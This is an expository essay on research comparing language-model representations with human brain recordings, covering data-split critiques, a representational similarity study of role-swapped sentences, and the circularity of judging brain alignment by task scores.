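Hadidi and colleagues first published their work as a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who has worked on encoding models for years, replied with an *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He thought the paper was "unequivocally correct" about the shuffled splits but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field.

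Nastase checked papers by several research groups, including his own, and found that they had held back continuous stretches of the recordings for testing. He admitted that the selection was biased, but it suggested that most published work doesn't have the problem. He also pointed out that many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016. He finds the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used rather odd. The three sets come from ten, five and five people, and two of the sets use isolated sentences or very short passages. The link between next-word prediction and brain alignment, which disappeared in these recordings, had also appeared in a study with about 100 people.

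The published paper is worded more carefully. Its title describes spurious alignment as something that "can emerge", and the paper states that it is not a "blanket critique of the field".

The studies by Toneva and her colleagues mostly avoid the shuffling problem. Nastase lists the 2022 subtraction study among those that tested on separate scanner runs. Aw and Toneva held back one of the chapter's four runs at a time and discarded 20 seconds of data from each end of that run. Word rate can't explain much in the Harry Potter recordings, because the words appeared at a constant rate. It could explain more in the film recordings, because people in the film sometimes talk quickly and sometimes not at all. The position of a word in its sentence could matter for both.

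*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) also found evidence for context. It compared the brain activity of people looking at photographs with a language model's embeddings of the captions, such as one about a person walking a dog under a blue sky. Embeddings of whole captions matched the activity better than averages of the embeddings of their words, in every region tested. The viewers weren't reading the captions, so the timing and position of words can't account for the difference. The test is limited, though, because each caption describes a single scene and the picture makes it obvious who is doing what to whom.

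In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) reports that the correlations between models and brains hold up under several other checks, including one that reduces the dimensions of the hidden states. So the match seems to be real, but most of what researchers have explained about it concerns words.

### The same words in different roles

In natural stories, the words and the way they are combined change together, so their effects on brain activity are hard to separate. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, with mostly the same words within each group. One group includes "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and sentences that swap the roles, so the director might bring the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read each sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner.

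Fodor and colleagues didn't train an encoding model. They used representational similarity analysis, which asks whether sentences that are alike for a network are also alike for the brain. It has three steps:

1. For every pair of sentences, calculate how similar the two patterns of brain activity are.
2. For the same pairs, calculate how similar the network's two embeddings are.
3. Rank the pairs both ways and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

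Suppose the sentences are "The dog chased the cat" (A), "The cat chased the dog" (B) and "The puppy chased the cat" (C). A network whose representations depend mostly on the words might rank the pairs AB, AC, BC, from most to least similar. Brain responses that depend more on who chased whom might rank them AC, BC, AB. The differences in rank are 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. It is negative because AB, the pair with swapped roles, ranks first for the network and last for the brain.

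The method doesn't use regression, so it avoids the problem that a flexible fit can make almost any network resemble the brain. It also works for representations that aren't lists of numbers, such as diagrams of a sentence's structure. But like the similarity scores for the sentences about Lilly and Imogen, it can miss a distinction stored in a small part of an embedding.

The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs. The interesting ones are the 918 pairs from the same group, where the words are nearly the same. Fodor and colleagues calculated the similarity of each pair in several ways. One method averaged the word embeddings, which ignores word order. Another used embeddings from five transformers and averaged the five correlations. A third used a graph of how the parts of the sentence relate. The role-based model has separate embeddings for the agent, the thing acted upon and so on, and compares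 the sentences role by role.

They also asked 502 people online to rate how similar the sentences were. For the 918 pairs, the table shows how well each measure matched both these ratings and activity in the brain's language network. The brain correlations are averages over the 30 readers and allow for differences in sentence length.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with brain | Correlation with human ratings |
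|---|---|---|
| Word averages | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Sentence graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-based model | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Ratings by GPT-4 | – | 0.838 |
| Human ratings | close to 0 | – |

Transformers did better than word averages but worse than the role-based model, as the researchers had predicted. They conclude that the brain is sensitive to who does what in a way that transformer embeddings are not. They don't claim that transformers lack this information. When they asked GPT-4 how similar the sentences were, its answers matched people's more closely than any other measure did.

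This is the kind of evidence that Toneva and Wehbe's argument lacked, because the brain recordings here distinguish meanings that word averages conflate. But the effect is very weak, since a correlation of 0.070 accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in the rankings. The winning measure also depends on annotations of semantic roles. GPT-4 supplied these, so a transformer could identify the roles well enough to build the model that outperformed the transformers.

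The last row of the table raises the most doubt about using brain recordings as a yardstick, because people's own judgements of what the sentences mean hardly correlate with the brain activity of people reading them. The ratings themselves were consistent, with a reliability of 0.954 out of a possible 1 on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared sentences side by side and the readers saw them one at a time. That may be part of the explanation. But a network that agreed perfectly with the raters about which sentences meant similar things would have scored about zero on the brain test, below the role-based model.

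The published reviews of *When word order matters* raise other doubts. One reviewer noted that the structural models matched the visual cortex best, and matched other areas less well once the researchers had controlled for activity there. The visual cortex presumably doesn't process who did what in a sentence, so some of the match may come from how the sentences look on the screen. Fodor and colleagues reply that the models rank in the same order after this correction. The reviewer also pointed out that one of the transformers did best across all 5,778 sentence pairs, where the words differ as well.

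The language network may be the wrong place to look for high-level meaning. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared models with the brain at many points during training. The match with the language network followed the models' growing command of grammar more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning, which kept improving after the match had levelled off. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina et al., 2025) found that models also predict activity in regions that respond consistently to a concept, whether it is presented in a sentence, a cloud of related words or a picture, even where those regions respond only weakly to language. A concept such as "bird" is much simpler than a plot, but this finding suggests that a search for meaning should include regions outside the language network.

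### Judging the brain measure by tasks

Merlin and Toneva returned to the subject in 2026 with *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well, and compared them with closely matched models that were better aligned with the brain. The comparison covers more than 200 tasks in the same five areas as Holmes.

This design is cleaner than comparing ready-made models, which differ in size, training text and much else. But the training could still damage more than its target. Length and position account for much of what networks predict in some brain recordings, so the training could make a network worse at predicting the brain by disrupting its information about where words are. The network might then do badly at syntax for reasons unrelated to how the brain handles meaning.

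The larger problem is that the comparison is circular as a test of the 2019 proposal. Toneva and Wehbe wanted brain recordings because tasks hardly reach high-level meaning, but this comparison uses tasks to judge whether matching the brain is useful. If the badly aligned models do worse on the tasks, brain alignment goes together with abilities that tasks already measure. If they do just as well, the recordings may reflect meaning that the tasks miss, or sentence length. Task scores can't distinguish these possibilities, so no result on the 200 tasks could show that the recordings capture meaning that the tasks miss.

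The same circularity was present in 2019, when the altered versions of BERT were checked with agreement tests. It is hard to avoid, because a brain score can show that a model and a brain are alike but not in what respect. *Back to the Feature* (2026) makes this criticism of summarising alignment in a single figure generally. *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (Abdou, 2022) describes an earlier critique by Gauthier and Ivanova, who found that the usual ways of scoring sentence meanings decoded from the brain couldn't distinguish between models trained for very different tasks.

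Some circularity is harmless, since it is reasonable to require a brain measure to agree with existing tasks. Nobody would trust a new thermometer if its reading for boiling water differed from that of every old one, and a brain measure that ranked a random network above a trained one should be distrusted for the same reason. But agreement with existing tasks can't be evidence that the brain measure captures meaning those tasks miss.

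To find a distinction that existing tasks miss, researchers would need two networks that do equally well on those tasks but differ in how well they predict brain recordings. They would also need to know where in the text that difference arises. Suppose it arises mainly in scenes where the reader knows that a character is lying. The researchers could then write pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character is lying, and test both networks on them with a probe or a question. If the network that predicted the recordings better also did better on the new stories, the recordings would have led researchers to a distinction that the old tasks missed. The new stories would also be a labelled task, but nobody had thought of writing it before researchers used the recordings.
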